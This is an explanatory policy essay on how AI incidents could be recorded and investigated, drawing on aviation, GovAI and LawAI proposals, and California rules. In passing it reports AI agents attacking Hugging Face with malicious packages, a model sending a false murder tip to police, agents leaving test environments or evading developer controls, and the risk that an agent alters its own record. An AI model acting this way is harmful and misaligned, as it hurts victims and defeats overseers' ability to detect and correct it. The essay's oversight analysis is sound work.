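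Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a similar recorder for robots and other autonomous systems in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). It would continuously store a machine's sensor data and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why it caused an accident. Winfield and Jirotka argued that without one, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible and the public would be unlikely to trust the machines. For a software agent, the equivalent record would include its inputs, its commands and their results, and its chain of thought. Unlike an aircraft, an agent might be able to alter its own record, so the record would have to be kept where the agent couldn't change it.

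The comparison with aviation is limited because an AI system's records are harder to interpret than an aircraft's. Engineers know what an altimeter reading means and how the position of a control affects an aircraft's flight. A language model's activations have no such agreed meaning, and its chain of thought may leave out what influenced the model. Investigators would therefore learn much more from a recorder about what an agent did than about why it did it.

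AI incidents can also go unnoticed for months, unlike plane crashes. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic did not detect this until late September. A 72-hour deadline does not prevent such delays if it starts only when the company finds out. Privacy is another problem, because a recorder for chatbots would have to store the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, whereas pilots accept a cockpit microphone as part of the job. Recording agents in a company's own tests and internal work, where the attack on Hugging Face began, is much less of a problem.

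Unlike air crash investigators, AI investigators can restart the system from the moment before it went wrong, as often as they like. To do so, they need the exact version of the model and a working copy of the environment it ran in. A law that required only the equivalent of a flight recorder would make developers keep the log but let them delete the model.

Aviation also shows that a good investigation may not be enough. Data from the Lion Air 737 MAX's recorder soon showed that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US regulator reminded pilots how to respond but let the 737 MAX keep flying. Less than five months after the Lion Air crash, the same system activated on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and the crash that followed killed 157 people.

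### Proposals for reform

GovAI argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the industry learns from them. Its policy brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
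4. Require more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by trying out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

The second recommendation would probably have made the most difference to whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents were copies of an internal model undergoing a test. The third and fifth would close the gap that LaRoche describes. Victims need attribution because someone who runs a software registry and finds hundreds of malicious packages can't ask the developer for its logs without knowing whose agents uploaded them.

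LawAI has drafted more specific changes for California. Developers would have to report any incident in which a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if no one is harmed. The Office of Emergency Services could compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems with the help of outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. They would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting them by failing to look for them.

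California may adopt some of this. In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state officials for recommendations on several changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. The recommendations, released in November, include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and authority for the state to order a shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of these proposals would presumably need new legislation. The state has already passed laws to certify independent verification organisations and register AI auditors, but it does not yet require developers to have their safety claims verified.

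### Objections to stronger powers

Large developers can probably afford investigations. The inquiry into OpenAI's agents took three investigators six days at the company and about $400,000 of free model use. That amount is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a tiny fraction of OpenAI's. It doesn't include the time of OpenAI's own engineers, and an inquiry with the power to examine training would cost more. These costs are good reasons to reserve independent investigations for serious cases, as GovAI suggests, and to be careful about imposing them on small developers.

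A duty to report near misses could send regulators more trivial reports than they can use. Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts flagged 9.2 million of them, but only four incidents proved serious. Under the federal guidance, however, a near miss has to create a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which is a much narrower test than showing signs of internet access. Regulators could ask for individual reports of specified events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and for totals of the rest. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to sort incident information among the important choices California still has to make.

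The most difficult objection is that companies may become less candid. Hoefer points out that a useful incident report describes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, and that a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer wants to establish the same facts. An engineer who expects the report to be used in court will write a vaguer one. The legal risks may also grow. LawAI thinks it is arguable that the main US law against hacking already covers attacks by a company's agents, and wants Congress to extend the law explicitly to developers who recklessly cause such attacks.

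Aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots in the United States report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules. If they report within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. The EU's Code of Practice gives AI companies a weaker protection, which is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In November the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent.

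An overly generous safe harbour would let a company escape the consequences of recklessness by confessing first. Protecting the report makes more sense than protecting the conduct it describes. A regulator could reduce or waive a company's fines if it reports promptly and completely, and increase them if it conceals what happened, while leaving victims free to sue using evidence other than the report. It is unknown whether AI companies would report candidly under these rules, which is a good reason to run the trial GovAI suggests.

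Regulators may also lack the staff to use the powers they get. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which usually deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Even the three specialists who investigated OpenAI's agents had to leave most of the reading to AI models. The EU's power to appoint outside experts helps, and LawAI proposes the same for California, but many people with the right skills work for AI companies or depend on them for access. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, and other states could use fees to pay for technical staff, though they would be competing with the companies for the same people. One of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic, and one of the paper's advisers has gone to OpenAI.
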